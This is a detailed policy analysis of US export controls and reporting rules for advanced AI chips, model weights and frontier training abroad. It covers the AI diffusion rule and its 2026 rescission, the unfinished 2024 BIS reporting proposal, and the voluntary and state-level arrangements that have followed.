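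The low-volume exception let universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses receive chips directly from the exporter without a licence, but not through a distributor. The exporter had to tell BIS about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H200s, and the buyer had to certify that it was within its annual limit.

Above that limit, BIS expected to approve licences until the country reached its cap, and after that it would refuse them. The 50,000 H200s in the Abu Dhabi example have a total TPP of 792 million, so if an Emirati company had bought them, that one data centre would have slightly exceeded the country's cap for three years. The cap could double if a government gave the United States security assurances, but the list of countries that had done so was empty when BIS published the rule.

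An American developer buying the same chips for its own site in Abu Dhabi was in a better position, because BIS promised a presumption of approval for companies headquartered in the United States or a favoured country, wherever they were building. It was less clear whether BIS would count their chips towards the Emirati total.

### Universal and national validated end users

For the largest projects, BIS split the 2024 validated end user programme in two. Universal status was for companies headquartered in the United States or a favoured country. With one approval, a company could build data centres anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, though it had to give BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. National status was open to companies from anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but each approval covered only one country.

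BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips going to either kind of validated end user did not count towards the country's cap, so a government that wanted a very large AI industry had a strong reason to help its companies qualify. For example, in November 2025 G42 received approval for up to 35,000 GB300s, with a combined TPP of more than 1.1 billion. That is well above the rule's cap for the whole of the UAE, but below the 1.58 billion that the rule would have allowed one national validated end user at the time.

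BIS said it had set the national allocations about a year, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. An approved company in the middle group could build a very large cluster, but if BIS's forecast was right, it would always be behind the leading labs.

Universal validated end users had to keep their computing power in certain places:

- No more than 25 per cent of it could be outside the United States and the favoured countries.
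- No more than 7 per cent could be in any single country outside that group.
- A company headquartered in the United States had to keep at least half of it there.

Under the AI diffusion rule, a US company that owned the equivalent of a million H200s would have needed to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, with no more than 70,000 of those in the UAE. These limits applied to chips the company and its affiliates owned, so it could have rented more from someone else.

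The most direct restriction on training was a condition of both kinds of status. A validated end user could not train a 4E091 model outside the United States and the favoured countries, "in whole or in part", unless BIS authorised it. Microsoft, for example, could have used universal status to build a data centre in Abu Dhabi and run its best models there for customers in the Gulf, but it would have needed BIS authorisation to train them there. It could have fine-tuned an existing model there, using up to 25 per cent of the operations in the original training.

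This promise applied to American companies as much as to anyone else, which is unusual in US export law. It bound only companies that had asked for approved status in order to get chips. A developer using chips that it already had, or that it had bought under an ordinary licence, would have been subject only to the terms of that licence. If an American developer rented chips from an approved Emirati company, the promise would have been the Emirati company's, and whether it covered the developer's training would have depended on whether renting out the chips counted as training on them.

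#### What approved companies had to do

The rule's security provisions required data centres to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, and to have an outside assessor certify this every year. Server areas could not have windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours, unless the site had an intrusion detection system and could respond within 15 minutes. Companies could not employ anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military in a sensitive role, and they had to remove Chinese-made AI chips and advanced networking equipment from their supply chains. They also had to keep the chips from being used for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses.

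BIS required a company to store model weights on machines that held no other organisation's data. The company also had to work out how fast data could leave through every connection to those machines. If the weights could leave through a connection in six months or less, the company could allow access only through a narrow interface that let users do specific things, such as ask the model questions. Two terabytes of weights, for example, could leave within six months at about 127 kilobytes per second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection, so almost any normal connection would have needed this protection.

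As in the 2024 programme, approved companies had to report on their chips every six months. BIS now required a count for each site, including chips the company had lost or sold, but only national validated end users had to list their customers. To get that status, applicants had to explain how they would prove that their chips had stayed in the right country. BIS suggested timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers, because a signal takes longer to return if the chip is far away.

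The reports still didn't have to cover the size of a training run or any safety test. But companies needed BIS's permission for any 4E091 training outside the favoured countries, so BIS would have heard about the most important runs before they started, at least from those that followed the rules.

### The case for the rule

The best argument for the rule is that a training cluster is easier to control than the weights it produces. A cluster big enough to train a frontier model is enormous, takes a long time to build and uses as much electricity as a town, while the finished weights fit on a few hard drives. If someone steals the weights, no government can get them back, and the thief can remove the developer's safeguards. Officials should therefore address security before the model exists, when they can still influence where the cluster is built and who guards it.

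BIS thought that even a single theft of model weights could be extremely harmful, for example if a terrorist group got a model that could help it make biological weapons. Good security at American labs wouldn't help much if they also kept copies of their weights in poorly protected data centres abroad. A host government might also seize the chips, or pressure a company that depended on it for land and power.

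The worldwide licence requirement was also meant to deal with Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. BIS had no easy way to see where those chips were going. When controls cover only a list of risky countries, smugglers can move to one that isn't on it. BIS faced that problem again in November 2026, when it singled out five countries where it thought the risk of diversion was too high.

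Supporters could also point out that the rule was less harsh than it sounded. Most countries in the middle group had no prospect of using 50,000 H200s by 2027, so the cap mainly affected the few that planned very large data centres. Companies in the middle group could keep using American models over the internet, and those that wanted to build at scale could do so by accepting audits and security standards that a careful operator might want anyway. By making access to chips conditional on these standards, the US would have raised security around the world, which it would struggle to do by treaty.

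That argument holds only if frontier training continues to need huge clusters and a lead of about a year is worth having. If a lab could reach the same capabilities a few months later with a small fraction of the computing power, the rule would have imposed large costs for a short delay.

### The case against it

The Trump administration objected mainly to the rule's burden and complexity. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation". The rule was clearly complex, since a chip exporter had to know the buyer's location, headquarters, parent company and total purchases that year, and sometimes how much everyone else in the country had bought. BIS had estimated in January 2025 that the rule would add only 800 submissions, which looks low for a worldwide licence requirement,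 even one with so many exceptions.

American developers also had reasons to dislike the rule. BIS itself accepted that they might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead. A shortage of electricity delays large data centres in much of the United States, while the Gulf states can supply a great deal of it quickly. A company that wanted to train its best model in the Gulf would have needed permission from BIS, which had written the rule to discourage such training.

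Allies objected to how BIS grouped countries. It put Poland, Portugal and Greece, all members of NATO and the EU, in the same group as countries with which the United States has no alliance. The split also fitted badly with the EU's single market. A German company could have bought chips freely for Munich but would have needed a licence or another exception to move them to its own site in Warsaw. Kharon reports that BIS, in its May 2025 announcement, complained that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". This seems to me the strongest objection, because BIS never published a convincing explanation of why it favoured Spain over Portugal. It gave two general criteria, measures against diversion and an environment that would encourage companies to use AI in line with American interests, but didn't show how each country had scored.

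Critics also warned that countries facing a cap would turn to Chinese suppliers. A government that couldn't get enough Nvidia chips might invite Huawei to build its data centres, and that government could be hard to win back once its engineers were used to Huawei's software. The danger was probably limited in early 2025, when Chinese factories were struggling to make enough good AI chips for China, but it would have grown over time. The rule set allocations only until 2027, so a country planning its infrastructure for ten years had good reason to look for a supplier that wouldn't ration its chips.

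Finally, it was doubtful that anyone could enforce controls on weights. BIS conceded that people can store, copy and transfer them with "basic computer technologies". If the Saudi company had copied its model to London, it's not obvious how an American official would have found out. The threshold was also only a rough guide to capability. DeepSeek's V3 used about 2.8 million chip-hours, which at 40 per cent utilisation is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or one twenty-fifth of the threshold. The rule would have exempted V3 because it was open, but a closed model of the same quality, trained with as little computation, could also have been exported anywhere.

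These doubts are serious, but they don't make a control on model weights useless. The EAR have controlled blueprints and source code for decades, and those are just as easy to copy. Export controls on information work mainly because large companies don't want to break the law, and in 2025 only a few large companies had models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A weights control would have done little to stop a spy or a determined smuggler, but it could have made an American lab more cautious about putting its best model in a data centre abroad, and given BIS a way to punish a cloud company that helped to move one.

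### Eighteen months on the books

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 for the main security requirements. On 13 May 2025, it announced that it would rescind the rule. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2025), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told staff not to enforce it in the meantime. BIS promised a "much simpler" replacement.

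The announcement did not remove the rule's text from the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS took a long time to act. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March. BIS had said this rulemaking would rescind parts of the diffusion rule and offer a more streamlined framework for exporting American AI technology.

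In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the BIS press release counted as a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress and the GAO before the rule can take effect, and Congress can then vote to overturn it. BIS had not sent the press release to either.

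GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May 2026, treated BIS's planned rescission of the diffusion rule separately from its decision not to enforce it. GAO found that the rescission wasn't ready for review because BIS had only said that it would start the process. It noted that one version of the press release said BIS had "announced" a rescission and another said BIS had "initiated" one. But GAO found that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, because it applied to everyone the diffusion rule covered, had future effect and carried out a policy.

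Commerce argued that it had merely told the public how it would use its discretion, and that this wasn't a final action under the test courts use to decide when a company can sue an agency. The GAO replied that the test didn't apply to congressional oversight. An agency can publish a draft or ask for comments without making a rule, but BIS had told its staff to stop and hadn't presented the instruction as a step towards anything.

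The GAO also declined to apply an exception for internal procedures, because the instruction suspended other people's obligations to get licences and file reports. It compared the case with one from January 2026, in which a regulator told credit unions in a press statement that they no longer had to report certain fees.

The GAO's decision seems right. Agencies routinely choose which cases to pursue, but a promise not to enforce a rule against anyone is much closer to repealing it, and BIS was openly treating the promise as a repeal. The decision's practical consequences were limited because GAO decisions don't bind the executive branch, and the GAO couldn't make BIS start enforcing the rule.

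The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the diffusion rule "remains legally in effect" and that they should keep checking transactions against it. Suppose a Polish company had bought 3,000 H200s in August 2025. The order exceeded the low-volume exception, so the exporter formally needed a licence, although it would not have needed one before January 2025 and would not need one today. The government generally has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. General Prohibition 10 could also apply to companies that later serviced or resold the chips, if they knew about the missing licence.

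A prosecution would have been very unfair, since the exporter could show it had relied on BIS's own announcement. Prosecution was never likely under this administration, but a bank lending for a data centre, or a lawyer certifying a company's compliance with export law, can't rely entirely on who is in office. The developers in the earlier examples had the same difficulty with their weights, because 4E091 was still on the control list.

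According to Morrison Foerster, parts of the diffusion rule had written older BIS guidance into the regulations, and companies were also unsure whether those parts still applied.

### The formal rescission

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the AI diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 as one of several parts of the remote access rule. BIS says this formalised what it had announced in May 2025. It did not quite deliver the promised simple replacement. Instead, it returned to a list of restricted destinations, added five countries and focused its new effort on Chinese companies' remote use of chips.

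The effect on offshore training depends on the developer. BIS gave up its claim over a Chinese developer's finished weights, but it can now control the developer's use of rented chips at a much lower threshold. American developers gained the most freedom. They no longer face caps on the share of their computing power abroad, conditions on where they keep their weights, or a ban on frontier training in the Gulf in exchange for easier access to chips.

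BIS kept the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for chips and a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM). The exception lets private companies outside the D:5 countries and Macau receive chips to develop, make or store products containing them, provided that neither their headquarters nor their customers are in those places. It matters more now that chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand need licences, because companies can still assemble servers there for customers elsewhere. Companies can't use the exception to get chips for training a model.

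The diffusion rule created three licence exceptions. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed "a number of" exceptions and kept ACM, which suggests that it removed the other two. It is still unclear how much of the 2024 validated end user programme is back in force. The country caps and the direct product rule for weights could not work without the licence requirements that BIS removed.

| Removed | Kept |
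|---|---|
| Classification 4E091 and the licence requirement for closed weights | The worldwide scope of the direct product rule for chips, section 734.9(h) |
| The direct product rule for weights trained abroad, section 734.9(l) | Licence Exception ACM, for companies that make or store chips and servers |
| The worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips | The older licence requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 |
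| The list of 18 favoured countries and the AIA exception | The older licence requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever they are |
| National compute caps and the low-volume exception | The 2024 idea of a validated end user for data centres, though its exact terms are uncertain |
| Universal and national status, with their caps, training limits and security duties | |

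## What would the 2024 proposal have made US developers report, and has anything replaced it?

In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring US developers to report every quarter any training run above 10²⁶ operations, wherever the computers were. It never finalized the rule. As of December 2026, no federal law requires developers to report training runs, at home or abroad, and the arrangements made since then are voluntary.

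The proposal was much milder than the AI diffusion rule, which BIS published four months later. As the law firm Steptoe explains in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal would have let BIS collect information but not order a developer to change anything, so a company could have kept training a model after reporting an alarming test result.

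### What triggered a report

*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) would have required a notice from any "covered U.S. person" that conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or that acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. Planning to do either within six months would also have required a notice.

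BIS took most of this from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order set a lower networking threshold, 100 gigabits per second, and counted only machines in a single data centre. BIS dropped the single-site condition, perhaps because developers were starting to link sites together.

The 50,000 H200s in the Abu Dhabi example show how far apart the two triggers are. At 16-bit precision, their combined peak is about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, half the cluster threshold. At 8-bit precision, it is 9.9 × 10¹⁹, still just under the threshold. BIS didn't say which precision to use, so a cluster of 60,000 H200s could have been above the threshold or well below it.

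An American developer that trained a model on the same cluster for three months would still have had to report the run, because at 40 per cent utilisation the cluster passes 10²⁶ operations after about 58 days. The duty would have applied even though the developer was renting and the chips were in the Gulf, because the training triggered it and BIS set no condition about where the training happened.

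The BIS proposal left unclear whether developers had to add together the operations used in different stages of training. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning, but applied the threshold to a "training run". A developer that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning afterwards could argue that these were two runs and that neither needed a report. BIS closed this gap in the diffusion rule by adding later training to the total.

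Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. BIS planned to cover these models in a separate survey.

### The timetable and the questions

Companies would first have emailed BIS a short notice of their plans for the next six months, due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct an answer that BIS found incomplete, or seven days if BIS only wanted something clarified.

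How much warning BIS got of a training run would have depended on when the developer decided on it. For a 90-day run starting on 1 March, a developer that had planned it by mid-January would have reported on 15 January, and BIS could have had answers to its questions in late February, just before the run began. If the developer had decided in late January, its first notice would have been due on 15 April, and it would have answered BIS's questions in the second half of May, when the run was nearly over.

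The questions had to cover these subjects, though BIS could add others:

- training activities, under way or planned, and how the company protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them;
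- anything else about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

The question about model weights would have been the most useful for monitoring offshore training. If a copy of the finished model stayed on servers in Abu Dhabi, BIS would have had a reason to hear about it, which it does not get from a chip licence without such a condition. In red-teaming, BIS was particularly interested in whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, could influence people or events, or could copy itself.

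A company with nothing new to report would still have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about eight weeks of one person's time each, which seems low for questions about the security and testing of a company's most valuable product.

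The new section of the regulations contained no penalties of its own. Hinckley Allen, another law firm, warned in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* of civil and criminal penalties for not complying. Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the statute behind the proposal, wilfully refusing to supply information is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run, so the prospect of prosecution would probably have worried executives more.

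### Who would have had to report

BIS's definition of a covered US person had four parts: US citizens; permanent residents; any entity "organized under the laws of the United States" or of a jurisdiction within it, "including foreign branches"; and "any person (individual) located in the United States". Applied to a run in Abu Dhabi above the threshold, it gives these results:

| Who trains the model | Would it have to report? | Where the doubt lies |
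|---|---|---|
| A US company, through its own Emirati branch | Yes | None, since BIS named foreign branches |
| A US company's subsidiary, incorporated in the Emirates | Not in its own right | Its American parent might count as conducting or planning the run |
| A French company with a research office in California | Not in its own right | Its staff in California are covered as individuals, and a US-incorporated subsidiary is covered as an entity |
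| A French company with nobody in the United States | No | It may employ Americans in Paris |

Foreign subsidiaries matter most, because companies routinely set them up to own data centres and employ people abroad. BIS's definition has no test of ownership or control. There is a precedent for one in the Treasury's Iran sanctions, which bind foreign companies that Americans own or control.

BIS could still have argued that the parent had to report. If engineers in California wrote the code, chose the start date and received the weights, the parent would naturally be described as conducting the run, even if the subsidiary paid for the electricity. A parent that approved the budget would also "plan" the run in the ordinary sense. But the argument would be much weaker if the subsidiary had its own managers, researchers and money. The parent could avoid the cluster trigger more easily, because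 a subsidiary that bought the chips would be the company that came into possession of them.

Taken literally, the definition also covers every American engineer working on the run, including those employed by the Emirati subsidiary or the French company. BIS can't have wanted individual employees to email it reports each quarter, and it described the companies it expected to hear from as "well-resourced technology companies". A sensible official would have read the definition's coverage of individuals as applying to people who train models for themselves rather than for an employer, though hardly anyone does that at 10²⁶ operations.

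Because the last part says "individual", only a human being would have qualified as a US person by being in the country, whereas section 744.6 of the EAR counts anyone in the United States, companies included. A French company with an unincorporated office in San Francisco would therefore have stayed outside the rule as a company. It could also have had its Californian staff do the research while colleagues in Paris ran the training.

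Like the French company with no American presence, a Chinese developer renting chips in Malaysia would not have had to report under the proposal, which mainly covered developers that export controls don't restrict.

### Why BIS relied on a law from 1950

Section 705 allows the President to get information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or otherwise, require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. It explicitly covers information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 executive order delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

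BIS has long used section 705 of the Defense Production Act for industrial surveys, often because the Defense Department or NASA wants to know about a supplier base. A typical survey covers employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. The 2024 proposal would have added AI developers to the regulations for those surveys. Section 705 applies to any person, but BIS drafted the proposal to cover only US persons, which left doubt about whether it reached foreign subsidiaries.

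BIS tied the proposal to national defence by noting that manufacturers of military aircraft, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI models. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies could build the most advanced models, whether those models were reliable enough to put into weapons and secure enough to withstand attack, and whether it should prepare for an adversary using one.

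BIS had already asked for this kind of information once, without a new regulation. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. The proposal would have made reporting a standing duty and extended it to companies that BIS hadn't identified.

### The objections

Critics of Biden's order, many of them Republicans, said it stretched the Defense Production Act too far. Congress passed the Act to mobilise factories during the Korean War, and they saw using it to collect chatbot test results as safety regulation that Congress had never voted for. BIS relies on the Act's express permission for industry studies and on its own account of how defence companies use AI.

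That answer works well for questions about how many companies have large clusters, but less well for the open-ended last subject on the list from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS weakened its case in the press release by describing the information as vital for making sure that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". That is the language of product regulation, and an industrial survey can't enforce standards. A court would probably have upheld a survey of the industry, but a permanent reporting system aimed at the safety of each model would have been more open to challenge.

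Companies also had reason to worry that a single file of every leading lab's training plans, security measures and dangerous test results would attract spies. BIS anticipated this concern, noting that section 705 forbids officials to disclose the information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. This protects companies from careless or indiscreet officials but does little against hackers. BIS accepted that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it.

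The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wanted BIS to go further. In its comment, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), it asked for a confidential channel for AI company employees, a registry of large collections of chips, and broader quarterly reports that would give a more accurate picture of safety practices. A registry that followed chips abroad would have dealt with part of the subsidiary problem, since BIS would have known about the Emirati cluster whoever owned it. But it would have cost more to run and overlapped with export licensing.

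Critics made the same complaint about this threshold as about the diffusion rule's, that the number of operations used in training is a rough guide to a model's ability. This matters less for a reporting duty, because an unnecessary report wastes a few people's time, whereas an unnecessary licence requirement can stop a sale. The more serious fault is that the threshold could have missed a capable model trained with less computing. BIS could only have fixed that by lowering the threshold or asking about abilities directly.

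Because BIS never issued a final rule, it never had to answer the comments formally.

### What happened to the proposal

Hinckley Allen expected a final rule within months. AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies (2024) still listed the proposal as unfinished in November, just after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered agencies to review what they had done under it and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

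BIS seems to have neither finalized nor withdrawn the proposal. Withdrawing it would have changed little, since a proposed rule binds nobody and this one cited the revoked order as part of its authority. A future administration that wanted the same reporting duty would do better to issue a new proposal, partly because ordinary flagship models may now exceed the reporting threshold, which almost no model did in 2024.

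The revocation left section 705 and the 2012 delegation in place, so BIS could send AI companies another mandatory survey without an order like Biden's, as long as the Defense Production Act is in force.

#### Is the Act still in force?

Section 705 is among the parts of the Act that were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The same parts expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress didn't extend them until November, according to the Congressional Research Service, so they lapsed for several weeks.

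The Defense Production Act seems to have had one more short extension. On 18 September 2026, Fox News's *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the Act would expire in December. Congress had just passed a stopgap law funding the government until 11 December. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law also extends several unrelated powers to that date. The article doesn't mention the Defense Production Act, but the law is the likeliest source of the new deadline.

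BIS probably has the power to demand information from AI developers today, but could lose it within a week if the Act lapses. A House bill would extend the Act to 2031, and *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the responsible committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. As of mid-August, the bill had no Senate companion. Another short extension looks more likely than a long lapse, since the Pentagon depends on the Act for much more than surveys.

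President Trump has mentioned the Act as a tool against AI threats. Phillips reports that the president thinks existing law already gives the government enough power, and that experts warn nobody has tested these Cold War powers on frontier models. Trump's remark was about emergencies and has not led to a new reporting rule.

### Making cloud companies report on foreign customers

In January 2024, eight months before the developer proposal, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report on certain foreign customers. Each company would have had to verify its foreign customers' identities and make sure that its foreign resellers did the same. If it knew that a foreign customer's work could result in training a large AI model that might be useful for cyberattacks, it would have had to tell Commerce, normally within 15 days.

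The report would have identified the customer, estimated the number of operations in the training run, and stated when the run was expected to start and finish and what precautions the customer took to protect the weights. Commerce could also have told providers to restrict or close accounts linked to particular foreign people or countries. The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Trump had ordered the identity checks on 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office, and Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the reports on AI training.

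Between them, the two 2024 proposals would have covered a fair share of the world's large training runs:

| Developer | Whose computers | Who would have reported the run |
|---|---|---|
| American | Anyone's | The developer |
| Foreign | An American cloud company's | The cloud company, if it knew |
| Foreign | A foreign cloud company's | Nobody |

The middle row would have covered a Chinese developer renting from an American company in Virginia, and probably one renting from the same company's branch in Malaysia. If the American company worked through a Malaysian subsidiary, coverage would have depended on whether Commerce treated the subsidiary as a reseller. A Norwegian cloud company renting to the Chinese developer would have had no duty to report.

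Cloud companies could estimate from a customer's rentals whether it was able to exceed 10²⁶ operations, but not whether it had done so in a single run. They also risked losing business, because a foreign customer that disliked handing over its identity papers could move to a provider outside the United States. Commerce proposed to waive the identity checks for companies with good programmes against abuse.

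Commerce does not appear to have completed this rule either. The part about AI training lost its legal basis when Trump revoked Biden's order. The identity checks rest separately on Trump's 2021 order, so the administration could finish that part without reviving Biden's. For now, the nearest equivalent is the customer checks that providers must do under the November 2026 remote access rule, which are meant to find Chinese ownership and don't produce reports on training runs.

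### What developers must report in December 2026

There is no general federal duty to report a training run, though some federal rules produce related information. For example, exporters must report certain chip shipments to American companies in Malaysia and four other countries, but those reports cover the hardware rather than the training runs.

The government learns most of what it knows about frontier models from companies that volunteer the information. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presented the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

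In June Trump went further with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

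The June order has little in common with the 2024 proposal, which would have required developers to report a run to BIS before or during training if it was large enough. Under the order, officials see a model close to its release because of what it can do, and only if the developer takes part. The place of training doesn't matter, so a model trained in Abu Dhabi could go through the same process as one trained in Texas. But if a developer trained a model abroad and kept it for its own researchers, there would be no release to trigger the 30 days.

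Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Reporting isn't on that list, so the clause would not stop BIS from sending another survey, but it does show that the administration was leaning against mandatory rules for AI models in June.

Outsiders don't know exactly what companies have agreed to provide. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House intended to show the finished framework only to selected companies. In a letter dated 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, 2026). The public doesn't know whether the framework includes questions about where a model was trained or who holds copies of the weights.

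On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's own directors to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and talked of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to put the steps into law later.

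Several academics told the AP they were unconvinced. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing after recent hacking incidents. An auditor can be a real improvement on having none, particularly for a company whose subsidiary trains models abroad, because auditors are used to looking at whole corporate groups. Whether these auditors will do so depends on what the companies hire them to examine. Trump said the same day that data centres might be "forced to go overseas" if local opposition continued. If that happened, it would matter more whether the audits covered foreign subsidiaries.

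The firmest reporting duties in the United States are now in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the law a year after it passed, argues that how California implements it will affect AI governance well beyond the state. The law gives the state information that the federal government has no general right to demand, but it doesn't require developers to give notice before each training run.

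#### Proposals in Congress and from Anthropic

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme before deployment. Companies that deployed such a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill applies to deployment in American or foreign commerce, so a company that wanted American customers could not easily avoid it by training abroad. It has not become law.

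On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and allow evaluators to work inside their companies. The government could block training it judged too risky. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

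A power to block training runs goes far beyond the 2024 proposal, under which BIS could only ask questions. It would also need some form of advance reporting, since officials can't block a run they don't know about. Evaluators inside a company would be better placed than BIS was to learn about a run in Abu Dhabi, and they wouldn't have to wait for a quarterly email. But Congress would still have to decide which companies the law covered. If it copied the 2024 definition, a developer could put its riskiest training in a foreign subsidiary and argue that the power to block did not apply there. A test based on control of the subsidiary would prevent most of this, but it would cause another argument with foreign governments about American law on their territory.

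Amodei's ideas have found few allies outside Anthropic so far, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) in the conservative magazine *National Review*. Federal legislation has largely stalled under Republican control, though Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January. Their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill but may get an equally cold response from the White House, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump could veto a reporting law, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

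## What reach does US law still have over frontier training abroad?

BIS can still decide who gets a large cluster of advanced chips in much of the world, but no rule in force governs how a permitted developer trains a model on one. How much control that leaves depends on the developer and the location, so the six cases below vary both and keep the training run the same. In each case, a developer trains a closed model for 90 days on 50,000 H200s or their equivalent, which at 40 per cent utilisation takes about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. That would have been enough to trigger a report under the 2024 proposal and to bring the weights under the AI diffusion rule, had either been in force. Nobody involved is on the Entity List, and the model isn't for an army or an intelligence service.

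### A US developer in Norway

The developer can ship its chips to Norway without a licence, so BIS has no application to refuse or approve with conditions. To be able to do either, BIS would have to change the rules, for example by adding Norway to the five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary could do that quickly, though it is hard to imagine for a NATO ally.

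Engineers in California can log in to the overseas cluster without a licence, because renting out computing power isn't an export and section 744.24 concerns only customers from China, other D:5 countries and Macau. The only risk to the developer is that a large Chinese tenant in the same data centre could delay the developer's chips.

The developer's American staff can work freely on the run, since section 744.6 mainly restricts help with weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. The weights can stay on Norwegian servers or move to California or a third country.

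Nobody has to report the training run to BIS. If the chips ship from an American port, the exporter files the shipment's details with the US authorities, but servers shipped directly from Mexico to Norway create no such record. BIS might learn about the cluster from a press release. It would know more if the developer had built in Malaysia, where, according to Stan, the exemption for American companies depends on monthly reports.

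BIS would not learn when the run started, how many operations it used, how the model did in tests for dangerous abilities, or how many copies of the weights were in Norway unless the developer volunteered the information. California might learn some of this under SB 53.

### The same developer in Saudi Arabia

Now the developer needs a licence even though its headquarters are in the US. BIS could refuse, although its October 2023 policy presumed approval for most controlled destinations outside the D:5 countries and Macau. It would more likely grant the licence with conditions. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* doesn't detail the conditions on the 2025 approvals for Humain and G42. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the conditions a "vague mandate" and wants Commerce to publish them.

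Who holds the licence affects how much control BIS has over the developer. A developer that buys the chips and puts them in its own building deals with BIS directly. If it rents from Humain, Humain answers to BIS, and the developer has to follow only what Humain writes into the rental contract. BIS could still require particular terms in that contract, but it would depend on a Saudi company to enforce them against an American one.

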